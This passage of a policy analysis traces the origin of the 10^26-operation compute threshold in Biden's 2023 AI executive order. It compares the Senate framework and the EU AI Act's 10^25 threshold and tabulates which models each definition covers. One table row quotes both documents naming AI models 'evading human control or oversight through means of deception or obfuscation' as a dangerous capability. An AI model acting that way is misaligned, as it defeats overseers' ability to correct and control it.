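The Commerce Department could change the thresholds after consulting the State, Defense and Energy departments and the Director of National Intelligence, and the order required it to update them regularly. Commerce could have lowered the model threshold far enough to cover GPT-4 without asking the president.

The cluster limit really is a speed, unlike the model threshold, and the two fit together:

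10^26 operations ÷ 10^20 operations per second = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days.

No cluster trains at its theoretical maximum speed. At 40% of that speed, a cluster at the order's limit could train a reportable model in about 29 days. Such a cluster would need about 320,000 A100 chips. Ten thousand A100s, a very large cluster in 2023, reach only about 3% of the limit. Like the model threshold, the cluster limit was meant for machines that companies had not yet built.

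The 10^26 figure also appears in a plan to make American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained powerful models. The plan's interim test applied only if a training run used more than 10^26 operations and the cluster reached the size limit, so a foreign customer could have avoided being reported by renting a cluster half the size for two months instead of one.

A senior official told reporters that, as far as he or she understood, the threshold "will not catch any system currently on the market". The official called it mainly a forward-looking measure for the next generation of models, according to CIO Dive. The White House therefore exempted existing models deliberately and openly. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's training compute, so the White House must have relied either on outside estimates or on what the companies told it privately. If it relied on the companies, they would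 have helped to set the threshold even if none of them had suggested a number.

CIO Dive also reported that the threshold applied to all the order's safety provisions, including NIST's work on testing standards, but the order set no minimum number of operations for that work. It told NIST to write guidelines for developers of AI, "especially of dual-use foundation models".

### From Anthropic's filing to the order

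The order used Anthropic's number for almost the same purpose, 20 weeks after the company filed it. Anthropic had filed it with an agency of the Commerce Department, the department that the order then put in charge of the reports. Anthropic's staff also had many opportunities to recommend a number to the drafters between the White House meeting in May and the July commitments.

The public evidence establishes only that Anthropic had an opportunity to recommend 10^26 to the people who wrote the order. No published email, meeting note or recollection shows anyone at the company doing so.

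Someone with technical knowledge worked on the order's wording, which differs from Anthropic's. Anthropic wrote of FLOP, while the order also counts integer operations and defines both kinds. This presumably closes a loophole, since a developer who trained a model with integer arithmetic could otherwise report very few floating-point operations.

No company seems to have publicly requested the order's threshold for biological models, which is 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower than the general one. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated that 10^26 operations would cost about $69 million on Nvidia's H100 chips, or $104 million after allowing for bugs and failed runs. At the same prices, 10^23 operations would cost about $100,000, so a university laboratory could reach the lower threshold. Companies trying to confine regulation to a few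 giants would probably not have asked for a threshold that low.

The dates don't establish whether officials or the companies suggested a number first. Texas Public Radio (2023) described the order as "months in the making", so work on it may have overlapped with the June filings. Officials could even have mentioned a number to the companies before they filed, though there is no evidence that they did.

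### *Frontier AI Regulation* and the order's wording

*Frontier AI Regulation* appeared on 6 July, between Anthropic's filing and the order. In an appendix on legal definitions, Anderljung and colleagues twice gave 10^26 FLOP as an example threshold. A regulator could presume that any foundation model trained with more than that amount might be dangerous. It could also exempt everything below the threshold, so that academics and small developers could be certain that the rules did not apply to them.

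The appendix gives the usual reasons for using compute and adds that a company that can afford so much of it can probably afford to comply. Anderljung and colleagues suggested lowering the threshold as training methods improve, using a formula tied to new models' results on standard tests. They compared this to how American law adjusts sums of money for inflation. The executive order instead left the adjustment to the Commerce Department's judgement.

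The appendix also describes a problem with open-weight models: someone could download a model trained with just under 10^26 operations and train it further until the total passed the threshold. It proposes minimal requirements for releasing models that used 10 or 100 times less compute than the threshold. The order's interim conditions included no such requirements, so if the drafters used the appendix, they did not adopt all of it.

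There is better evidence than the number that a drafter had read the paper. Both documents list examples of dangerous capabilities:

| *Frontier AI Regulation*, July | Executive order, October |
|---|---|
| Allowing a non-expert to design and synthesise new biological or chemical weapons | Making it much easier for non-experts to design, synthesise, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
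| Unprecedented offensive cyber capabilities | Powerful offensive cyber operations, through automated discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities |
| Evading human control "through means of deception and obfuscation" | Evading human control or oversight "through means of deception or obfuscation" |
| Highly persuasive, individually tailored disinformation | No equivalent in the definition |

The paper and the order both use the odd phrase "through means of deception and obfuscation", which two groups of writers are unlikely to have come up with separately. Either someone working on the order took it from the paper, or it came from a common source. The shared concern with weapons and hacking is weaker evidence of a link, since many people in 2023 worried about both and could have listed them independently.

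The two documents also have a similar structure. The paper recommends setting standards for developers, requiring registration and reporting to give regulators visibility, and enforcing the standards, possibly through licences. The order includes guidelines from NIST and reports to the Commerce Department, but no licences.

Unlike the order, the definition by Anderljung and colleagues leaves out models that do only one thing, such as designing toxic compounds. They thought more targeted regulation might suit these models better. The order's biological threshold is consistent with that advice, but the paper gives no number for it.

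### Was the paper independent of the companies?

*Frontier AI Regulation* had authors from both AI companies and outside research organisations, so even if the number came from it, it would be hard to conclude that the government followed researchers rather than companies. The paper gives its highest level of credit, for writing, research and setting the direction, to Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI and to Jade Leung and Cullen O'Keefe of OpenAI. Eight of the 24 authors listed an affiliation with an AI company or its research arm: four with OpenAI, two with Google DeepMind, one with Microsoft and one with Cohere's nonprofit arm. Another author had worked on the paper as a contractor for OpenAI.

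None of the authors was at Anthropic, but the acknowledgements thank Clark for feedback. They also thank Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, and Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on risks from advanced AI. All three saw the ideas early but may not have endorsed them.

The publication dates don't show whether 10^26 originated with Anthropic or with the paper. Anthropic filed its comment 24 days before the paper came out, but Clark had seen the work early, and a draft had already been circulated and discussed at a workshop. The number could have passed from the draft to Anthropic or from Anthropic to the draft, or it could have reached both through conversation.

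Something similar happened with OpenAI's formula. In June, OpenAI suggested licences for models likely to be more capable than those "previously shown to be safe". The paper's appendix discusses nearly the same approach, regulating only models more capable than those known to lack dangerous capabilities. Two of the paper's lead authors worked at OpenAI, so the company's filing and the paper were partly the work of the same small group of people, or at least of colleagues.

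Anthropic's filing and *Frontier AI Regulation* were not independent sources for the 10^26 figure, though an official who read both might have thought that a company and a team of outside researchers had settled on it separately. It would also be a mistake to cite the paper now as evidence that the companies had nothing to do with the number.

Most of the paper's authors worked at universities, think tanks and other organisations outside the AI industry, and OpenAI never adopted the number in its own filings that year, so it would also be wrong to treat the paper as a company document. Anderljung and colleagues did not identify who wrote the appendix. They warned that rules may favour industry because governments need expertise from the companies at the frontier, a problem the paper itself illustrates. They recommended getting detailed input from academia and civil society before implementing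 any of their proposals.

### RAND's part in the drafting

RAND, a research organisation that has long advised the US government on defence, was more directly involved in the order. Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, described its role in a letter to RAND's president, Jason Matheny (2024). According to the letter, Matheny acknowledged days before the signing that RAND had helped the White House with the order. Politico reported in December 2023 that a senior RAND information scientist and other staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts, particularly for section 4, which contains the 10^26 threshold. A RAND spokesperson described the organisation's contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions.

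In his letter, Cruz called section 4 a plan to control speech, although the section's reporting duties concern training, security and testing. He also described Open Philanthropy as the charitable arm of the AI companies, but it was funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who had also invested in Anthropic. However, Cruz took his account of the drafting from Politico, and RAND disputed the extent of its role but not that it had one.

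Cruz also pointed out that the order contained all six recommendations that RAND's Jeff Alstott had made to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023. Much of the order had probably been written by then, since it was signed only six weeks later. If RAND was already helping with the draft, Alstott may have recommended what he knew was likely to be in it. The match would then confirm RAND's involvement without showing that the ideas began there.

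RAND also had links to the companies. Matheny was one of five members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has the power to choose some of the company's directors. Tasha McCauley, an adjunct at RAND, sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023. These links don't establish that either person acted for a company. The trust's members hold no financial stake in Anthropic, and McCauley left OpenAI's board after helping in the board's failed attempt to dismiss Altman. Matheny had also worked in the Biden White House, so he had little need for an introduction from Anthropic.

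Open Philanthropy funded both RAND and a wider group of advisers. It gave RAND $16 million in 2023 for work on potential risks from advanced AI, according to the letter. That October, Lazzaro (2023) summarised another Politico investigation, which found that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks.

The fellowships could help to explain why people in Washington were thinking about biological weapons and loss of control, but they don't explain the figure of 10^26 operations. Many of the fellows worked in Congress, which did not write the order, and neither Lazzaro's summary nor Cruz's letter says that a fellow proposed a compute threshold.

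A foundation is not a regulated firm either. If its grantees chose 10^26 because they feared that the next generation of models would be dangerous, then a small group with shared views influenced the order, and people may reasonably object to that. It would count as regulatory capture only if the group was serving the companies' interests, knowingly or not. The personal links are a reason to investigate, but any stronger conclusion would require evidence of the drafters' aims.

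### Why 10^26 is an easy number to choose

The Understanding AI article *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained* called the threshold arbitrary and noted that GPT-4 had reportedly taken about 2×10^25 operations to train. This suggests that the White House simply wanted to exempt existing models and picked the next power of ten.

A threshold ten times lower or higher would have served that aim badly. A threshold of 10^25 operations would probably have covered GPT-4. One of 10^27 would have been nearly 50 times GPT-4's estimated compute. At the growth rates Amodei gave the Senate in July, the largest training runs would have reached that level between 20 months and almost four years after GPT-4's release, so the government would have waited a long time for its first report.

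*Frontier AI Regulation* estimated in a footnote that 10^26 operations would cost around $100 million or more in compute, close to what Clark calculated the following year. In March 2024 he thought that very few American companies had spent that much on one run. The figure is less certain than this agreement suggests, because with A100s at $2 an hour and 40% of their rated speed, the same run would cost roughly $450 million. Still, "about a hundred million dollars" is an easy way to describe the threshold to an official unfamiliar with FLOPs.

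All this makes the match between Anthropic's number and the government's less impressive. Suppose that four out of five people who independently wanted a simple threshold above GPT-4 would have chosen 10^26, while the fifth preferred something like 5×10^25. A drafter who copied Anthropic would have chosen 10^26 every time. The match then favours copying by only

1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 to 1,

which is close to no evidence at all. The "four out of five" is a guess, but even one in two would make the ratio only 2 to 1. The wording about deception and obfuscation is more informative, because hardly anyone would write it by chance.

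Others were also considering compute by then. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that "various scholars and AI labs" had supported a training compute threshold in recent years. Yacine Jernite, who led policy research at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, told ABC News in 2024 that the metric had emerged in "good faith" before the order. He thought it was already becoming obsolete, so he had no obvious reason to speak well of the people who came up with it. But he was describing the metric, not the choice of 10^26, and people acting in good faith could still have listened mainly to large companies.

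### Which explanation fits best?

The table ranks four possible origins, with the best fit at the top.

| Origin of the number | Fit with 10^26 | Fit with the timing | Fit with reporting rather than licensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Frontier AI Regulation*, or a draft of it | Exact, though only an example | Published nearly four months before the order | Good: it recommends reporting and treats licences as an option |
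| Anthropic's filing | Exact | Filed 20 weeks before the order | Very good: it proposes registering training runs |
| The next power of ten above GPT-4, chosen independently | Exact, if the aim was to exempt existing models | Possible at any time after March 2023 | None: it concerns only the level |
| RAND's own calculation | Unknown, because no earlier RAND figure seems to be public | RAND was involved before the signing | Unclear |

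Anthropic's filing meets all three tests as well as the paper does, and arguably does better on the last. The paper ranks first because the order appears to borrow its language, so the drafters had probably seen the paper, which contained the number. No similar evidence connects the drafters to Anthropic's filing.

The order's use of reporting rather than licensing shouldn't count for much in either case. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the government demand information from industry. A president can't normally create a new licensing system without Congress, so the White House had a good legal reason to ask for reports whatever the companies wanted. OpenAI and Microsoft had asked for licensing, but the order didn't include it.

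Independent choice by the drafters better explains why 10^26 stayed in the order than where it came from. Drafters who had read the paper already had the number and only had to decide whether to keep it. A round number just above GPT-4's training compute was convenient for a White House that wanted to look ahead. RAND is the least likely origin of the number, but it may well have been the route by which the number reached section 4. In the most plausible account, which combines several of these explanations, a figure circulating among company staff and policy researchers entered the draft through people who knew both groups, and stayed because it suited the government's aim.

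The companies' influence on the aim of covering only future models is easier to trace than their influence on the choice of 10^26. OpenAI had been asking since May for rules that applied only to future models, and all seven companies had agreed to the July clause that exempted the best models of the day. By October, the White House was presenting the same exemption as its own policy. It may have had good reasons to do so, since early notice is most useful for models that don't exist yet. But it had already negotiated the boundary with the companies when it chose a number for it.

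### Records that could settle it

No drafter seems to have explained publicly why the order sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. Ben Buchanan, the White House's adviser on AI, would be an obvious person to ask. In Popular Science's *Here’s what to know about President Biden’s sweeping AI executive order*, he compared AI policy to a decathlon, in which nobody gets to choose the events. This helps explain why the order covers so many subjects, but not why it uses this threshold. Fortune (2023) reported that Biden spent 70 minutes with his aides finalising the order on the Thursday before he signed it, though the threshold probably took up little of that meeting.

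The most useful records would be successive drafts of section 4.2 with their editors' comments. Under the Presidential Records Act, the public can request Biden's White House records from 20 January 2030, five years after he left office. But a president can restrict access to confidential advice for up to 12 years, and notes on a draft order probably qualify, so January 2037 is a more realistic date. A congressional committee or the sitting president could get access sooner.

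Anyone can already request the Commerce and Energy departments' copies of drafts under the Freedom of Information Act. But agencies can withhold their internal deliberations for 25 years, so they could withhold a 2023 draft until 2048.

RAND's own files may be the quickest way to trace the number, although the Freedom of Information Act does not apply to private organisations. In his letter, Cruz gave RAND until 27 September 2024 to explain its role in detail and identify everyone there who had advised the government on the order before its publication. A full answer would name the people who could say whether the number was already in the draft when RAND received it.

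## Wider definitions in the Senate and the European Union

No public record shows who chose 10^26 operations for the executive order, but other lawmakers' definitions offer an indirect test of whether the companies' advice narrowed the American ones. If it did, lawmakers who gave that advice less weight should have written wider definitions. A framework by two US senators and the EU's AI Act, both from the same year, allow this comparison.

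### A framework that named GPT-4

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published their framework for an AI law on 8 September 2023. Under the text from Blumenthal's office, companies would have to register with an independent oversight body if they developed "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" or models for high-risk situations such as facial recognition.

The senators gave GPT-4 as an example of what the law should cover, although the White House commitments of July had exempted it. They included no compute threshold and no exemption for models already on the market, as GPT-4 was.

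The senators put registration under a heading about licensing. To get a licence, a developer would have needed programmes for managing risk, testing models before release, governing data and reporting harmful incidents. The senators didn't explicitly say that every registered company must hold a licence, but WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023) interpreted the proposal as allowing only licensed companies to work on models like GPT-4.

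The facial recognition example widened the scope further, since a company could train such a model with a tiny fraction of GPT-4's compute and still have to register because of how people use it. The framework combined the licences that OpenAI and Microsoft wanted with something like IBM's focus on uses.

The framework was also vague. "Sophisticated" presumably covers Claude 2 and PaLM 2, but it is less clear whether it covers Llama 2. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that liked the framework, pointed out that an actual law would need specific criteria for which systems require a licence. It wanted thresholds that adapt as training methods improve.

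Altman and Microsoft had both asked for licensing in May, and Blumenthal said in September that his conversations with industry leaders, including Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had encouraged him. The senators seem to have accepted the licensing duty the companies preferred, but without the exemption for existing models.

### What Smith endorsed

Smith testified on the framework on 12 September. In his written statement, *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly* (Smith, 2023), he called the framework "a strong and positive step". He supported licences for a "discrete class of highly capable, frontier AI models" and was pleased that the senators sought to create a licensing regime.

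But earlier in the same statement, Smith had described frontier models as those that exceed the capabilities of released systems like GPT-4. That definition excludes GPT-4 from his licensed class, while the framework includes it. Smith didn't mention the difference. He may have been using "frontier" loosely, because he also repeated Microsoft's point about learning such models' limits from controlled releases, which seems to describe models that already existed.

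Senator Ossoff, who had pressed Altman for a definition in May, later raised the issue with Smith. According to the official record, the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2025), he asked whether a law should cover whichever models are the most powerful at a given time or every model above some threshold of capability or power. Smith called this "one of the critical questions" but did not choose between the two options.

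Smith explained why it was hard to define which models to regulate. A model like GPT-4 can do 10,000 things well, he said, and is fairly easy to regulate because only a handful exist. But an academic might build a cheap open-source model that does only four things well, and someone might use it to create the next pandemic virus. Smith wanted controls on that model too, but he didn't want licences that only a few big companies could get, or to require licences of people who didn't need them.

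Ossoff then asked whether Microsoft would need a licence to put a GPT model into its Office software, or whether the model would need one before OpenAI could offer it to Microsoft. Smith said it was "more the latter". He compared the developer to Boeing, which needs federal certification for a new plane before an airline can fly it, and used an imaginary "GPT-12" as his example of a model awaiting certification. Under the arrangement Smith described, OpenAI would have borne most of the burden of licensing models.

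William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, preferred regulation of how people use and deploy models. He doubted that a government could control the creation of models, since people could train them in any country and carry the parameters on a large USB drive. Senator Kennedy thought Congress was not nearly ready to write a bill that "looks like somebody designed it on purpose".

Blumenthal had hoped for legislation by the end of the year. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted news reports suggesting that the framework would become a bill, but AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* lists it only as proposed. In 2025 Blumenthal and Hawley introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers to join a Department of Energy testing programme before releasing their systems. The bill applies to systems above a compute threshold,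 counted in operations, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

### How general-purpose models entered the AI Act

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act regulated AI systems by their use, with the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software for choosing job applicants. General-purpose models fitted this approach badly because they have no single use, and lawmakers changed how the Act would treat them several times.

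| Version | General-purpose models covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Draft by the member states, June 2022 | Those with possible high-risk uses, unless the developer ruled these uses out | Duties for high-risk systems |
| European Parliament's position, June 2023 | All foundation models | Risk assessment and registration |
| Spanish plan, October 2023 | All foundation models, with extra tiers for "very capable" models and widely used systems | Transparency for all, more for the extra tiers |
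| French, German and Italian paper, November 2023 | All foundation models | Codes of conduct, at first without sanctions |
| Agreement, December 2023 | All general-purpose models, with an extra tier for those with systemic risk | Transparency for most, more for the extra tier |

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, added language on general-purpose AI in 2022 (Hendrix, 2023, *Experts Urge EU to Regard General Purpose AI as Serious Risk*). OpenAI was already lobbying on the subject that June, when three of its employees told Commission officials they were worried that general-purpose systems would count as high-risk by default. TIME obtained the Commission's record of the meeting and published the story a month after Altman had asked the Senate to require licences (Perrigo, 2023, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*).

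After the meeting, OpenAI argued in a September 2022 white paper that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not high-risk "by itself", although people could put it to high-risk uses. Under the Council's draft, a developer could avoid the high-risk duties by forbidding such uses in its instructions, unless it had sufficient reason to expect misuse. OpenAI objected that this exception would reward developers for not looking for misuse.

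That criticism is fair, since a developer that never investigated would have little reason to expect anything. OpenAI proposed to exempt any developer that forbade high-risk uses, checked periodically for misuse and took reasonable steps against it. OpenAI believed it already had such protections, so its proposal would have kept its own products out of the high-risk category.

In the white paper, OpenAI also opposed an amendment that would have made text generators high-risk if their output could pass for human writing. It preferred to rely on the Act's labelling rules. It wanted to be able to update its models for safety without a new official assessment each time, and it wanted minor uses, such as drafting job adverts, to be exempt.

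Parliament's June 2023 position omitted the amendment on human-like text, and Perrigo reports that lawmakers had added an exemption similar to what OpenAI had requested for minor uses. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group. However, Microsoft and Google had also lobbied to put the strictest duties on companies that apply AI to high-risk uses, so OpenAI was probably not solely responsible for the outcome.

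Parliament created a separate category for foundation models, with fewer duties, instead of classifying general-purpose systems as high-risk. Developers would have to assess risks. They would also have to register each model in an EU database before release, according to Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models*. Developers of generative models would also have to summarise the copyrighted material in their training data. The category had no minimum size, so it included GPT-4 and far smaller models.

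OpenAI told TIME that it supported the separate category, which would impose some duties on its current products. This suggests that it didn't always want those products exempt, although it was comparing the category with a stricter alternative. In May, Altman had told reporters that OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the Act, but he later said it had no plans to leave.

### The fight over a compute threshold

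The Council and Parliament then had to agree on one text in negotiations with the Commission. Spain, which chaired the Council in the second half of 2023, circulated a three-tier plan before a meeting on 24 October. According to Nyonic (2024), a German AI company, the plan would identify "very capable foundation models" by computing power. The EU was therefore considering a compute threshold before Biden signed his order on 30 October.

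Google tried to remove the compute criterion. Its October 2023 lobbying paper, *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*, called FLOPs, the amount of training data and the number of users "unsuitable to determine risk". In May, Google had asked governments to consider thresholds for size or capability, but it now wanted only capability thresholds, with performance tests that would work like crash tests for cars.

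Google gave the hypothetical example of two models trained with the same number of operations. One developer checks its data for bias and continually tests the model for safety, while the other does neither. Both models would fall on the same side of any compute threshold, though one would be much safer. Google also pointed to Mistral 7B and Meta's LLaMA as small models that performed surprisingly well, and warned that a compute threshold would leave out less powerful but potentially unsafe models.

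Google wanted binding rules for general-purpose AI only in high-risk applications, even though the law should cover more models if small ones can be dangerous. It wanted to leave the tests that define advanced models, and the duties of their developers, to voluntary codes or similar forums. It also admitted that performance tests were "still very nascent", so removing compute from the Act would have left regulators waiting for a measure that did not yet exist.

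The industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2023) organised a joint statement on 23 November that went further, claiming that nobody could measure whether a model was "very capable" or "high-impact". If that were true, a performance test would not work either.

The more serious opposition came from France, Germany and Italy, whose joint paper opposed statutory rules for foundation models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", as quoted in Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023). Developers would publish model cards (short descriptions of a model) but would face no sanctions at first, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023). TechInformed quoted the three governments as arguing that the risks lay in applications "rather than in the technology itself", which was almost the same argument IBM had made to the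 US Senate in May.

The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) attributed their change of position to pressure from domestic AI companies. The main two were Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, which were building foundation models to compete with American ones. They had good reason to fear duties that OpenAI and Google could more easily afford to meet.

Hacker (2023), a German law professor, thought complying with rules for foundation models would cost developers little. He cited an estimate by The Future Society, a think tank, that compliance would add about 1% to the cost of developing a model trained with 10^24 operations, or about $100,000 for a $10 million model. The estimate is only a rough guide because it appeared before the final duties were settled. Hacker also argued that fixing a fault once in the model is cheaper than fixing it in a thousand products built on it.

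The Commission proposed a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the rules. On 28 November, a group of AI experts warned the German government that dropping foundation models from the Act would be a historic failure.

### The agreement on 10^25

The final round of negotiations took 37 hours, according to *Statement by Commissioner Breton* (Breton, 2023). The agreement of 8 December required basic transparency from all developers of general-purpose models except those offering free, open-source models, according to *Here's how the EU will regulate AI tools like OpenAI's ChatGPT* (Deutsch, 2023). The agreement also created an upper tier for models with "systemic risk".

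Article 51 of the Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission* (2026), sets the threshold for that tier at 10^25 operations used in training. The EU presumes that a model above the threshold has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore systemic risk. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add models below the threshold to the tier. Developers in this tier must test their models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

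The EU's threshold is a tenth of the American one and about half of GPT-4's estimated training compute, so the Act probably covered a model already in use. Hacker put the training compute of ChatGPT and Google's Bard at about 10^24 FLOP, below that of GPT-4 and Google's new Gemini, so the EU's threshold separated the most advanced models from the ordinary chatbots of the time.

Mistral 7B was in no danger of crossing it. By the usual formula, a model with 7 billion parameters would reach the threshold only after training on

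10^25 ÷ (6 × 7×10^9) ≈ 2.4×10^14 tokens,

or about 240 trillion, 120 times as many as Meta used for Llama 2. Mistral could have had larger models in mind when it lobbied, but the agreement left its best-known product of 2023 well outside the upper tier.

The final Act still uses compute, which Google had wanted removed, but it has no separate tier for widely used systems, which Google had also opposed. The Commission called 10^25 an "initial threshold" that it could update and combine with other benchmarks, according to TechCrunch's *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time*.

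France and Germany later pushed to raise the threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The Commission planned to brief member states on possible changes that September. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. The threshold looked dated after two years of rapid progress, but the fact that models can do more with each operation is also a reason to keep it low. Anthropic proposed the same 10^25 threshold for the United States in 2026, combined with a financial threshold.

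### Was company influence weaker there?

Both cases fit the prediction. The senators named GPT-4, the EU chose a threshold that GPT-4 probably exceeded, and both also covered some much smaller models. At the least, this shows that lawmakers in 2023 could cover GPT-4, so exempting every existing model was a choice. Microsoft's president praised a framework that covered it.

Companies had more than a little influence in the EU. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* describes regulating model developers as one of the most contentious and heavily lobbied topics in the negotiations. EU policymakers heard from OpenAI, Google, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, and the EU moved from treating many general-purpose systems as high-risk to reserving its strictest model rules for a small upper tier.

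In Washington, OpenAI and Anthropic offered ways to define covered models that officials could adopt. In Europe, Google and the associations mostly argued against having such a category, so negotiators had no company threshold to copy once they had decided to create one. A wide definition might therefore reflect a lobbying mistake rather than a lack of access.

The EU also had few large developers of its own to protect. Its threshold of 10^25 applied mainly to American companies and did not cover Mistral 7B, much as the US threshold of 10^26 did not cover the American models of the time. Both thresholds were too high to cover the best-known products of domestic developers, so they could reflect the same kind of influence from different companies.

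The legal setting also helps explain the differences in scope. The EU was writing a product safety law, and it would be strange for such a law to exempt everything already on sale. Biden's order only required companies to report information, so it had less need to cover existing models. The Senate framework had no legal force, so Blumenthal and Hawley could write broadly without deciding which companies would have to comply.

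The American government also had doubts about broad duties before the companies made their 2023 proposals. In October 2022 it warned the EU that requiring all general-purpose developers to follow the Act's risk-management rules would be "very burdensome" and sometimes impossible, according to Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022). It reasoned that developers often can't see how customers use their systems. Altman testified seven months later, so his advice can't have prompted the warning, but earlier lobbying might have, since OpenAI had sent its own objections to Brussels a month before the warning.

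## Which models each definition covered

The EU's threshold was a tenth of the American one, and the Senate framework named GPT-4. These differences matter in practice only if some real models meet one definition but not another. If the narrower definitions covered only the largest developers' future models, every model they covered should have been released after GPT-4 by one of a few rich companies, and few of those companies' best new models should have fallen outside them. Developers have since released enough models to test this.

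### Five definitions and nine models

The table uses the boundary OpenAI's Anna Makanju gave Bloomberg in July 2023 (models more powerful than GPT-4), both readings of that month's White House commitments, and the American and European compute thresholds.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Beyond GPT-4 | July clause, fixed frontier | July clause, moving frontier | Above 10^26 | Above 10^25 |
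|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1×10^25 | No | No | No | Probably not | Probably |
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 8.4×10^23 | No | No | No | No | No |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | February 2024 | 5.0×10^25 | Arguably | Arguably | Arguably | Probably not | Probably |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8×10^25 | Yes | Yes | Probably not | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3×10^24 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
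| Grok-3 | February 2025 | 4.6×10^26 | Yes | Yes | Arguably | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5×10^26 | Yes | Yes | Arguably | Unclear | Probably |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Less than GPT-4.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Probably |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Not public | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably | Almost certainly |

The three capability columns are judgements, because neither OpenAI nor the White House said how to measure power. The columns for "Beyond GPT-4" and the fixed July clause match in every row, since GPT-4 was the strongest text model named in the clause. They could differ for an image generator that beat DALL-E 2. The July columns are filled in as if xAI, which makes Grok, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had signed the commitments, but neither did.

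Most of the compute figures come from Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of large models. The DeepSeek figure follows from the usual formula and the company's published numbers, 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.7×10^10) × (1.48×10^13) ≈ 3.3×10^24 FLOP.

Some of these figures are much more reliable than others. In Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, a "confident" estimate is accurate to within a factor of 3 and a "likely" one to within a factor of 10. Grok-3 would still be above the American threshold of 10^26 if its estimate were three times too high. Claude Opus 4 could be on either side of the threshold, because Epoch AI thinks its true figure is probably between 5×10^25 and 2×10^26.

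For several closed models, Epoch AI had to estimate compute from test scores. When it tried this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, an earlier and very efficient model, the estimate was 4.6 times the true figure. Epoch AI also named 22 models that it thought were below 10^25 but couldn't confidently rule out. A regulator relying on outside estimates would have trouble enforcing either threshold.

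DeepSeek-V3 is the model in the table that is hardest to reconcile with a compute threshold. It was better than the original GPT-4, but DeepSeek trained it with about a sixth of GPT-4's estimated compute, so it falls below even the EU's threshold.

The American threshold also left out many of the leading companies' models. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Three times GPT-4's estimated compute is 6.3×10^25, which is below 10^26. OpenAI had asked for a rule covering future models, and a rule for models beyond GPT-4 would have included these, so the 10^26 threshold was much narrower, at least until late 2025.

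### How many models had passed 10^26?

| Date | Models known or estimated to be above 10^26 | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023, when Biden signed the order | 0 | 0 |
| September 2024, when SB 1047 was on Newsom's desk | 0 | 0 |
| January 2025, when Trump revoked the order | 0 | 0 |
| Mid-2025 | 2, one of them speculative | 2 |
| September 2026 | At least 3, one of them speculative | At least 2 |

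In September 2024, ABC News found no publicly available model above the general threshold in Biden's order, though it thought some companies had probably started building one. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), published about a month after the order was revoked, reported no known model above the threshold either. The threshold therefore never applied to a model that the public could use.

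The order did cover training runs in progress, however, and Grok-3 came out less than a month after Trump revoked it. If xAI used 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each doing 8×10^14 useful operations a second, the run would have taken

4.6×10^26 ÷ (10^5 × 8×10^14) ≈ 5.8×10^6 seconds, or about 67 days.

Even with twice as many chips, xAI must have started while the order was in force, so it was probably required to tell the Commerce Department. No public record seems to show whether it did.

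The European threshold covered models much sooner. GPT-4 was the only known model above 10^25 FLOP in October 2023. Developers announced about two more a month during 2024, and Epoch AI's list of models above the threshold had reached 33 by mid-2025.

The figure for September 2026 is surely too low. Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, at about 5×10^26, as the largest known training run at that time, although xAI had released the model more than a year earlier. Epoch AI also estimates that training compute at the frontier has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth had continued from Grok-3, the largest run would have reached roughly 6×10^27 by September 2026, twelve times the figure for Grok 4. Growth has slowed, companies now reveal too little for outsiders to make an estimate, or, probably, both.

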